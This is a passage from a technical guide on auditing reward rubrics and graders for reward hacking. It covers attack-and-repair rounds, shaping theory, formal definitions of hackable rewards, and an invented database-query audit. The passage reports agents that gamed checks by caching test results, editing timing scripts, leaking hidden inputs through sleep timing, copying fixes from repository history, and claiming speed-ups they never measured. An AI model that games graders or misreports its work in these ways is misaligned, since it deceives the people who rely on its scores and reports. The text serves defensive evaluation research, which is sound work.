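| Original | 76% | 62% | 98% |
| After round 2 | 2% | 17% | 98% |
| After round 5 | 61% | 41% | 98% |
| After round 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The programs never changed, so at least 29 of the 49 attacks without hints failed after round 2 but passed after round 5. Without the relaxation, the round-5 grader stopped all 49, but it also rejected every honest attempt. The defences that the researchers had to relax therefore included those that would have stopped these attacks. If we compare only with round 2, the later revisions seem to have created these exploits, but at least 17 of them had also passed the original grader. An auditor should keep every version of the grader and replay every saved exploit after each revision, including those that an earlier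 revision closed.

A fixed set of saved attacks can reveal old exploits that have returned, but it can't include attacks devised in response to later repairs. In the same run, none of the saved attacks had passed since round 8, but the attacker that could read the code was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds. The 0% in the table therefore shows only that the repairs closed the old exploits.

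Each study supplies part of the comparison:

| Study | Old exploits scored under the revision | Fresh attacks on the revision | New exploits scored under the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Dai and colleagues | Each added criterion tested on the old exploit | Yes | Not reported |
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, for every version | Yes, during repair | Not reported |
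| Zeng and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |

The studies therefore provide good evidence that exploits remain after repairs, but little evidence about how often the repairs create them. (Theory can rule out some created exploits for certain kinds of revision.)

### When to stop

Many searches stop after several failed attacks in a row. If each attempt has the same chance of success and all $n$ attempts fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is

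$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attacker fails all three of its attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 63%. An attacker that succeeds more than half the time could still fail three times by chance. The limit falls to 26% after ten straight failures, about 10% after 29, and about 5% after 59.

Stopping after the first round in which all three attempts fail makes the result depend more on luck. Suppose the repairs make no difference and the attacker always has a 30% chance of success per attempt. All three attempts will fail in about 34% of rounds, so the search has an 88% chance of stopping within five rounds. An auditor should follow the first such round with a longer final test, using new attempts that don't count towards the stopping rule.

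Zeng and colleagues add two conditions to their limit of three failures. The system must have accepted at least one repair, and no earlier attack on the current version of the grader may have earned the target reward. The second condition prevents a run of failures from cancelling out an earlier success against the same version.

Three failures support a claim only about the attacker that failed, with the information and attempts it had. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the attacker couldn't see the grader and the tasks didn't share fixes. The attacker gave up after two rounds, and the system classified the grader as robust. But 61% of the saved attacks that Claude Opus 4.7 had made without hints still passed, the same share as before the repairs. When the attacker could read the code, it gave up after eight rounds, and none of the saved attacks passed.

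A limit on rounds or time restricts how much work an audit does, but reaching it is not evidence of security. Dai and colleagues stop after two rounds of repair and keep the task even if the attacker still wins. Zhong and colleagues ended their main KernelBench run after about 24 hours. After such a stop, the auditor can report how extensive the search was, how far the exploits' leads fell and which exploits are still open. Wang and colleagues' system also stops if the remaining flaws require a redesign, in which case the auditor should report the benchmark as still hackable.

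The best test is a stronger attacker that took no part in the repairs. In Zeng and colleagues' study, Opus 5 could originally hack 295 tasks without seeing the grader. After the repairs, 201 of those tasks (68%) withstood three such attempts. This is evidence that the repairs work against a model other than the one that prompted them, although three attempts are too few to show that any single task is secure. The attacker stops being independent once the auditor uses its exploits to make another repair. The final check then needs a different model, or a person who hasn't seen the earlier attacks.

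A claim about exploits in the revision should include the version tested, the attacker, what the attacker could see and the number of attempts. For example, "Claude Opus 5 found no exploit in 30 new attempts on the final version, with the grader's code visible" includes all four. That result would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 10% per attempt for the same attacker, and it would put no upper limit on a stronger attacker's rate.

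## What can be proved about changing a reward

Unlike a run of failed attacks, a mathematical proof can cover every possible behaviour, provided its assumptions hold. Theorists have identified changes to a reward that can't affect which behaviour is best, and have shown how easily a reward can conflict with what its designer wants.

### Rewarding progress towards a goal

The theory describes a task as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. For a bicycle, the state might include its position, speed and lean. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Each move earns a reward, and the agent tries to maximise its return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

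$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two moves later adds 8.1 to the return.

An agent that earns a reward only at the goal may take a very long time to find it, so developers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

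Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping avoids this problem. The developer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an additional reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Adding $F$ to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

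In a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the theorem with a bicycle on a small loop. A loop of three states is enough to show the arithmetic. The agent starts at A and moves to B, then to C. From C it can move to the goal, which ends the run, or back to A. The move to the goal earns 5, every other move earns $-1$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

A naive bonus adds 3 for every move towards the goal. The potential-based version uses potentials of 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 0 at the goal. The agent gets an extra 2.7 for moving from A to B and 2.4 for moving from B to C, and loses 6 whether it goes from C to the goal or back to A.

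| Behaviour | Return under the original reward | With the naive bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 2.15 | 10.28 | 2.15 |
| Circle forever | −10.00 | 11.03 | −10.00 |

The naive bonus makes circling the better choice, but the potential-based bonus adds up to zero over a full lap (2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0).

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a run of $T$ moves, the additional rewards sum to

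$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so only the first and last terms remain. The last term is zero if the run ends in a state with zero potential, and it shrinks towards zero if the run never ends. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

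Ng, Harada and Russell also proved, conversely, that any other kind of change except rescaling the reward can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some task. Such a change may still be safe in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the theorem holds even if the potential is wrong, as long as it is zero wherever a run of limited length can end. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can still slow learning by any amount, because it can steer the agent away from the states it needs to explore.

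Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof that it may, while *Length Value Model* (2026) says that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. Both can be right, because the terms still cancel if the agent loses exactly as much on leaving a state as it gained on arriving, but may not if the developer recalculates the potential in between.

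### Why shaping cannot close a loophole

The theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the old reward, even if that policy is an exploit. Suppose an agent scores 1.0 by overwriting the tests and 0.6 by fixing the bug. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so the exploit still leads by 0.4. This shaping is a harmless way to guide an agent through a long task, but a repair has to change which behaviour scores best. If an auditor finds that a proposed repair is potential-based, it therefore can't close the loophole.

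The theorem is useful for agents that earn rewards before finishing a task. Suppose a coding agent gets a point whenever a failing test starts to pass. It can keep earning points by repeatedly breaking and fixing the same test, much as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. If the number of passing tests is used as the potential instead, the agent loses the reward for fixing a test if it breaks the test again.

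Rewards that a language model writes usually don't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that its generated rewards lack this guarantee, partly because they leave out the discount. In the three-state loop, dropping $\gamma$ from the formula for $F$ would give the agent an extra 0.84 per lap. A one-time milestone bonus can't be collected repeatedly, but it can still change which run scores best. A bonus on every step can reward an agent for delaying the end of the task.

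Most rubrics score a response only once, when it is finished. The finished response is then the end of the run and must have zero potential, so potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every response to a given question. A new criterion that only some responses meet adds different amounts to different responses, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds up the shaping rewards over a whole response to get a bonus equal to the potential of the finished response. The classical theorem doesn't cover this case because the bonus differs between responses. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and the bonus stays below 1, every correct answer still beats every wrong one, but the bonus can change which correct answer scores best.

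A fallible judge can safely supply the potential if the developer saves each verdict and uses it both when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. An agent that fools the judge halfway through a task then loses that credit by the end. If the same judge also grades the finished work, the theorem does not protect against its mistakes in those grades, because they are part of the reward that shaping preserves.

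### When a reward and its purpose disagree

The formal definition of a hackable reward comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy, which the agent optimises. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

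$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy score and makes the work worse.

In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a fixed choice of which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single rewarded item. A rubric that awards 5 points for good advice but has no penalty for a dangerous error fails this test.

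Equal weights can cause the same trouble. If a proxy gives 1 for every room, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable as a pair. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

The results are much worse for agents that act at random some of the time, as language models normally do. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The reason is that a random policy's expected score is an average. Suppose there are three possible answers to a question:

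| Answer | True value | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Useless | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rubric ranks all three answers correctly. But a model that gives the good answer 70% of the time and the useless one 30% of the time has a true value of 0.7 and a rubric score of 0.7. A model that always gives the mediocre answer has a true value of 0.5 but a rubric score of 0.9, so training would favour it.

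The mediocre answer has the same true value as a mixture with 50% good answers, but the same rubric score as a mixture with 90%. Any mixture between those two percentages produces a reversal. Reversals are impossible only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem.

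The result is more permissive for a finite set of policies. For any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. An audit tests a finite set, so a rubric can pass the audit and still be hackable by a policy nobody tested.

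The medical rubric from the previous section shows how. After its revision, an honest answer scores 0.65 and a list of key terms scores 0.30. The revised rubric is unhackable relative to two policies, one that always gives the honest answer and one that always gives the list. An answer with invented studies scores 0.80, so adding a third policy that always gives that answer makes the rubric hackable, even though the first two scores stay the same.

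A published guarantee may cover only some policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable relative to a set containing only the best policy under that reward and a reference policy. The repaired reward could still rank other pairs of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Anyone reading a claim that a reward is "unhackable" should check which policies it covers.

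The definition requires a strict reversal, so a tie doesn't count. This affects how far the theorems apply to rubrics, because rubrics with yes-or-no criteria produce many ties. The response that puts Paris in Asia ties with the honest one at full marks, so the pair doesn't make the rubric hackable, although an auditor would count the response as an exploit. Even a useless rubric that gives every response full marks is unhackable under this definition.

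The proxy is the average score the judge actually gives, which may differ from what the written rubric requires. An auditor who changes the judge or its instructions creates a new proxy, even if the rubric stays the same.

The theorem about random policies assumes that every probability can shift a little independently of the others. The proof doesn't directly cover language models, because they have far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible partial texts, so their probabilities can't all shift independently. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of policies outside the theorem allow useful unhackable proxies and others don't. The theorem gives a reason to expect reversals in real systems but doesn't prove that they exist.

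The paper also calls its definition arguably too strict. The definition counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value even if training would almost never find it, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The paper suggests ignoring reversals in which the true values differ only slightly, and stresses that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

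### Rewards that leave something out

Skalse and colleagues' theorems show whether a reversal is possible, but not how much damage it could do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the damage from a reward that omits something people care about. Their model has four main premises:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
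- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The reward covers only some of the attributes, and any increase in one of those raises the reward.
- The agent keeps optimising until it reaches the maximum reward, or pushes the reward up without limit.

If the process settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could reduce one of those attributes a little further and use the freed resources to raise the reward.

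Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward is the sum of only advertising revenue and engagement quality, it is highest at about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

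The loss in this example is limited because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must make the result impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs can have this effect. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

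The conclusion can fail if an omitted attribute doesn't compete for resources or if its lowest possible value is tolerable. Stopping early can also help, since optimising the proxy often improves outcomes at first. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, and the reward matches people's values for the rest, any gain in reward is a real gain. But holding a large set of attributes constant is hard when nobody has listed them.

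Another remedy is to keep changing the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps can bring steady improvement if the reward always covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. People must replace the reward before other attributes become more valuable, and the agent must not waste resources. If the agent might waste them, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The proof supports repeated audits in principle, but auditors rarely know people's priorities this precisely.

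Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria don't satisfy the third premise, because once a response meets a criterion, improving that part further doesn't raise the score. A response that meets all ten criteria in a rubric can also be accurate and concise, and with a perfect judge, making it less accurate or less concise wouldn't raise its score. The rubric wouldn't prevent either quality from declining, but the theorem no longer implies that they will fall to their minimum.

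A fallible judge can bring back the incentive to add text. Suppose it credits a point 70% of the time if the response mentions it once, 85% if it mentions it twice, and 95% if it spends a paragraph on it. Lengthening the response then raises its expected score even after it has met the criterion. This may be one reason answers grew so much longer in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, although the model could also have added text to meet more criteria.

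### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues informally that if a penalty blocks an AI system's best option, the next-best option may be the most similar one that avoids the penalty. The idea is associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the article's thought experiment, programmers want an AI to make people happy but have to stop it from giving them heroin. The AI turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list, and later to paying people to administer heroin. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* makes a similar argument, reasoning that the banned behaviour probably scored highly under the original reward.

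The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching for options that score well, there must be too many similar options for anyone to check them all, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition because a designer can examine every square, and chess doesn't meet the third because its rules define a win exactly.

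We would have reason to doubt the prediction if capable attackers usually found nothing after a repair, or found only exploits unrelated to the blocked one. Fresh attacks on repaired rubrics and graders have high success rates, so exploits often remain, but most of those studies didn't measure how similar the new exploits were to the old ones. In Zeng and colleagues' Astropy task, the attacker replaced one comparison function and then its successor, as the argument predicts. BenchJack found no exploits on some benchmarks after three rounds, which is weak evidence against the prediction. A better test would measure how often a new exploit uses the same loophole as the one just blocked.

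A commenter on the Arbital page objected that nobody was likely to build a system that maximises a goal and uses improvised penalties to rule out bad solutions, because the approach was so clearly doomed. People who repair rubrics now do something close to this whenever they add a penalty for the latest exploit. The commenter could still be right that the approach works badly.

Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. Zeng and colleagues' isolated graders do this for files by accepting only listed outputs. This is much harder for open-ended writing because nobody can list every good answer.

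## One rubric audited from first draft to second revision

In an invented example, an agent has to speed up a database query and write a report. The query lists a shop's recent orders with their product details. It takes 5 seconds because it looks up the products one order at a time instead of all at once. The software's maintainers fixed this in a later version.

The auditor first writes down the intent. The query should return the same results at least twice as fast on any input, the report should name the true cause, and the agent should work out both the speed-up and the cause without looking up an existing fix. The first draft of the rubric has 10 points: 4 if the tests pass, 4 if the report states a speed-up of at least 2×, and 2 if it names a cause.

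The auditor then collects five runs, all of which name the true cause:

- H is honest. It fetches all the products at once, which cuts the time to 2 seconds (a 2.5× speed-up), and names one cause.
- A stores the correct results for the test inputs and returns them without running the query. Any other input produces an error.
- B changes nothing and invents a speed-up.
- C does the same work as H, but its report adds three guessed causes: a missing index, too little memory and a slow disk. All three are wrong.
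- D finds the maintainers' fix in the repository's history and copies it. Its query and report are the same as H's.

All five score 10. The first revision adds hidden inputs to the tests (4 points), has the grader time the query on hidden inputs (4 points for a correct query that is at least twice as fast), and gives half a point for each named cause, up to 2. The second revision keeps the first two criteria but gives 2 points for the true cause and subtracts 1 for each wrong one, with a minimum of 0 for causes. The sums below show the points for tests, speed and causes, in that order.

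| Run | First draft | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 + 0.5 = 8.5 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 |
| A | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| B | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 0 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 |
| C | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 |
| D | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 + 0.5 = 8.5 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 |

### Faults in the first draft

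Each of the four exploits uses a different loophole.

| Run | Fault in the first draft | Where the fault lies | Evidence that reveals the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The tests use only inputs that the agent can see | Wording (an evaluation logic gap) | The query's results on new inputs |
| B | The criterion asks for a claim that nobody checks | Wording | The query's running time |
| C | No criterion penalizes a wrong cause | Wording (a missed negative) | The finished report |
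| D | The agent can read the maintainers' fix | Environment (an answer within reach) | The agent's actions |

In real software work, coding agents often claim speed-ups they haven't measured. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,343 changes that coding agents had proposed to make programs faster or lighter. For 57.3% of them, the agent offered only reasoning or no evidence. Of the 82 changes the researchers timed, 32 made the program faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. An AI agent wrote the test programs, so some changes may help more in real use.

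Asking the agent to measure the speed-up wouldn't solve the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which an agent reported a 5.1× speed-up, of which 4.7× came from its changes to the timing script.

### Hidden inputs and independent timing

The first revision closes A and B. A's query fails on the hidden inputs, so it loses the points for both tests and speed. B's query still returns the right results, but it is as slow as before. If A had run the original query on unfamiliar inputs, it would have scored the same 4.5 as B.

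*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) shows how much hidden inputs can matter. On fixed inputs, one agent's program stored its result and appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the baseline, but on new inputs it was 20 times as fast.

Hiding the inputs may not be enough if the agent knows how they were made. In another task, agents could read the code that generated practice inputs. That code always put the target item in the same part of a list, and twelve submitted programs searched that part first. They failed only because the grader used a different generator that also put a match earlier in the list. In the database example, if every order in the visible data contains one product, a query that returns only the first product will pass, so the hidden data need some orders with several products and some with none.

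The new timing criterion has its own weaknesses. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly called a function with the same inputs, so the agent stored the first result and reused it. The database grader should therefore use a new input for each timing. An agent in Budanaz and colleagues' study tried to discover hidden values by making its program sleep for a time that depended on them, so that the reported speed would reveal them. This didn't help the agent, because the final grade used a second set of secret inputs.

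Timings also vary by chance. Sehgal and colleagues timed the old version against itself, and the two times differed by less than 5% for all but one of the changes. H's 2.5× is safely above the threshold, but a result near 2× would need repeated measurements.

### A new reward for guessing

The half-point for each cause was meant to reward a thorough diagnosis. But this query has only one true cause, so an honest report can earn only 0.5 of the 2 points. The other 1.5 points are available only for wrong causes, and C gets them all. Its lead over H rises from 0 to 1.5, so the revision created this exploit. C tied H under the first draft because that draft had no penalty for wrong causes, but the guesses earned no extra points.

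The auditor could have noticed the problem without thinking of C. H did everything the task required, yet its score fell from 10 to 8.5.

Models learn to exploit rewards like this. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports that an emotion-recognition model listed many emotion words because each extra guess improved its chance of a match. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model was rewarded for making the right calls to chemistry tools and not penalised for unnecessary ones. It made 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without answering.

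*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for the padded medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues also saw. It distinguishes recall, the weighted share of the rubric that a response covers, from precision, the share of the response's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Training on recall alone cut precision from 46.6% to 25.5%. A reward that combined the two raised precision to 53.2% and kept most of the gain in recall.

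### The second revision and the run that did nothing

The second revision applies the same idea to causes. C earns 2 points for the true cause and loses 3 for its guesses, so it gets 0 for this criterion and finishes 2 points behind H.

B gets 6 points for doing nothing, because the original query was slow but correct. That is 4 points less than the honest run H. But an honest agent that named the true cause and made the query only 1.8 times as fast would also score 6, and one that broke a hidden test while trying to speed up the query would score 2. B also loses no points for its invented figure, because neither revision checks the report's claims about speed.

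*Diff-SQL* (2026) describes a reward for training a model to optimise database queries. An unchanged query gets −0.1 and a broken one gets −1.0. A positive reward for unchanged queries would encourage the model to avoid risk by undoing its own improvements.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which multiplies correctness (0 or 1) by the share of running time saved. Under that rule, A and B would earn 0, the run with a 1.8× speed-up would earn 0.44 and H would earn 0.6. The auditor could use this for the speed points and count the cause points only if the query is correct and faster, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends for secondary criteria. But an agent that found the cause and couldn't fix the query would then get no credit for its diagnosis.

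### The copied fix

D still ties with H at 10 because both delivered the same query and report. To tell them apart, the auditor has to remove the fix from the history or inspect the trajectory.

Removing it can change scores considerably. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared the public version of SWE-bench Pro, in which agents could find the fixes in the history, with a cleaned version that had the same working files. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.45% of the public tasks and 50.58% of the cleaned ones, but most other models' scores barely changed. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), none of eight models scored higher after similar cleaning, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points.

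Developers can easily miss part of the history. The earlier setup in *Claw-SWE-Bench* removed the link to the online repository but left the later commits on the agent's machine. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes a safer method, which is to delete all links and references to other versions, then create a single branch that ends at the version the agent has to repair. This keeps the earlier history, which an honest agent may need. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that web searches and the repository's history can lead to the same fix, so blocking only one isn't enough.

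Inspecting trajectories is less reliable. In the SWE-bench Pro comparison, the researchers counted a confirmed leak only if a successful run displayed the exact commit containing the fix. They found this on 4.67% of tasks for Opus 4.6, but its score fell by 6.87 points after cleaning. The count misses agents that saw the fix another way, such as in a nearby commit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with cleaned histories and a judge that gave zero reward to successful hacks. That judge examined the submitted code and the grader, so it probably couldn't have caught D if the fix had still been available.

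### A second honest run

The auditor also tries a second honest run, H2, to see whether the penalty is too harsh. H2 does the same work as H and names the true cause, but it also blames a slow disk. It scores 4 + 4 + (2 − 1) = 9 under the second revision. That score seems fair, because the report contains a mistake and H2 still beats C by 1 point. But D beats H2 by 1 point, which is another reason to remove the fix from the history.

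The deduction is fair only if the slow disk isn't a cause. A shorter running time doesn't prove that an explanation is right. Sehgal and colleagues describe a change meant to fix slow paging through a database. It cut the running time from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, but the program made about 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system and read about 2.5 times as much data. It also ran 32 threads instead of 19, so the gain may have come from doing more work in parallel.

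In the database example, the auditor can count the product lookups before and after the fix, then run the original query on a faster disk. If the faster disk helps, the answer key is incomplete and H2 should get its point back.

### What the new penalty might encourage

Because the cause points can't fall below 0, an agent with no idea of the cause loses nothing by guessing one. If the guess has probability $p$ of being right, it earns $2p$ points on average, while naming no cause earns 0. If wrong answers could push the cause points below 0, a single guess would raise the agent's average score only if $p$ were above 1/3.

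A second guess doesn't raise the average score. Suppose the query has one true cause, and the agent's two best guesses are right with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2$. Naming both earns 1 point if either is right, for an average of $p_1+p_2$. Naming only the first earns an average of $2p_1$, which is at least as much. The best strategy is therefore to name exactly one cause, however weak the evidence. H2 would have scored 10 if it had left out the disk, even if it had good reasons to suspect the disk.

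*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) tests how well AI agents diagnose system failures. It combines the precision and recall of the causes they name into an F1 score. If the auditor multiplied this score by 2 to get the cause points, H2 would get 1.33 and C would get 0.8, for totals of 9.33 and 8.8. A second cause would then be worth naming if it were more than half as likely as the first. This would penalize honest uncertainty less, but it would leave C's score closer to H's.

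A re-attack on the second revision should also look for these exploits:

- Vague causes: "inefficient data access" is true of almost any slow query. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained for factual precision added true but general statements that had less to do with the question. The criterion should require the report to identify the repeated product lookups.
- Combined causes: a judge might count "repeated lookups, made worse by a slow disk and too little memory" as one cause.
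- Hedged causes: the agent could move its guesses to a list of "areas to investigate". The rubric has to say whether those count.
- Avoiding the decision: the agent could ask the user for more information instead of naming a cause. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* reports that its coding model, Composer, learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

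### The audit record

Several sources suggest what a record should contain. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes Reward Reports, an earlier kind of record in which designers state what they expect from a system and keep checking its performance after release. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for confirming an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole. Wang and colleagues' template for BenchJack reports includes the file and line number of each flaw.

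*OWE-Bench* (2026) lists each exploit attempt with its reward, and keeps separate lists of borderline cases and actions judged acceptable. It requires the agent's commands to show the purpose of an exploit, because models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request, so that they don't end up in training data.

This record combines these ideas. To reuse it, keep the left column and replace the invented entries on the right.

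| Item | Entry for the database rubric |
|---|---|
| Version | Second revision, with saved copies of both earlier versions, the judge's instructions and the environment |
| Intent | Same results at least twice as fast on any input; true cause in the report; agent's own diagnosis and fix |
| Allowed | Database documentation; repository history up to the starting version |
| Forbidden | Later versions of the software; web searches for the fix |
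| Honest runs | H: 10; H2: 9; run with a 1.8× speed-up: 6 |
| Search for exploits | Four exploits written by hand with the rubric visible; no automated search yet |
| Confirmation rule | The run breaks the written intent and scores at least as high as an honest run; for hidden actions, the commands must show it |
| Scores under the three versions | A: 10, 0.5, 2; B: 10, 4.5, 6; C: 10, 10, 8; D: 10, 8.5, 10 |
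| Leads over H | A: 0, −8, −8; B: 0, −4, −4; C: 0, 1.5, −2; D: 0, 0, 0 |
| Evidence | A: results on new inputs; B: running time; C: report; D: command that displayed the fix, with run and step number |
| Borderline cases | H2's wrong secondary cause: an honest mistake |
| Open problems | D ties with H; B ties with the 1.8× run; no penalty for an invented speed-up |
| Next changes | Remove later history and block web searches for the fix; give no speed or test points for an unchanged query; check the reported speed-up |
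| Next test | Rescore all saved runs, then make 30 new attacks with a model that took no part in the repairs |
| Files to keep | Full trajectories, submitted queries, reports, hidden inputs and timing results |
| Decision | Not ready for training or testing |

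## Effects on training and evaluation, and the alternatives

An audit can keep a faulty rubric out of use, but it is worth the effort only if it leads to better systems or more accurate test scores. Training on repaired rubrics produced better models in two studies, although in one the attacks and repairs accounted for only part of the gain. A third study found that leaky tests made almost no difference.

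### Training on repaired rubrics

*Rubric Armor* is the cleanest test of auditing rubrics before training, because Yang and colleagues finished all attacks and repairs before training started. They first tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses, where one response in each pair is known to be better. GPT-4.1-mini scored both responses against the rubric, and the rubric was counted as right if the better response scored higher. A tie counted as half right, so a useless rubric that gives every response full marks would get 50%.

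The repaired rubrics averaged 77.09%, compared with 72.80% when the attacks had no deliberate, confirmed defects. The best competing method, which refines a rubric by comparing several good responses, averaged 73.97%. The full method came first on seven of the nine sets.

Preference accuracy measures how well a rubric ranks ordinary responses, not how well it resists attack, because the worse responses weren't written to exploit these rubrics. A rubric could rank most pairs correctly and still give full marks to a response that says Paris is in Asia. The measure also doesn't account for how far apart two scores are, which matters in training.

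Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user queries. The repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons (five measures for each model) and trailed by less than half a point in the other two. The table shows one of the measures, each model's win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

| Model | Before training | Unrepaired rubrics | Best competing rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
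|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.93 | 30.24 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.15 | 42.43 |

The repairs added 6.2 points for the weakest model and 0.7 for the strongest. The paper reports one figure per setting and no margin of error, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

Models trained on repaired rubrics also did better on HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 hardest conversations in HealthBench. The 7B model averaged 32.20 across five aspects of quality, compared with 29.60 when trained on unrepaired rubrics. Tricks that work only on the training rubrics wouldn't have helped on this benchmark. But nobody counted exploits in the trained models' answers, so this is only indirect evidence that the models cheated less.

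### How much the attacks contributed

Dai and colleagues report larger gains for RRI, their system in which one model writes tasks and rubrics for another. They tested it on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 requests from clinicians. Compared with plain training on model-written tasks, RRI raised the score by 10.9 points for a 9-billion-parameter model and by 12.4 points for a 27-billion-parameter model.

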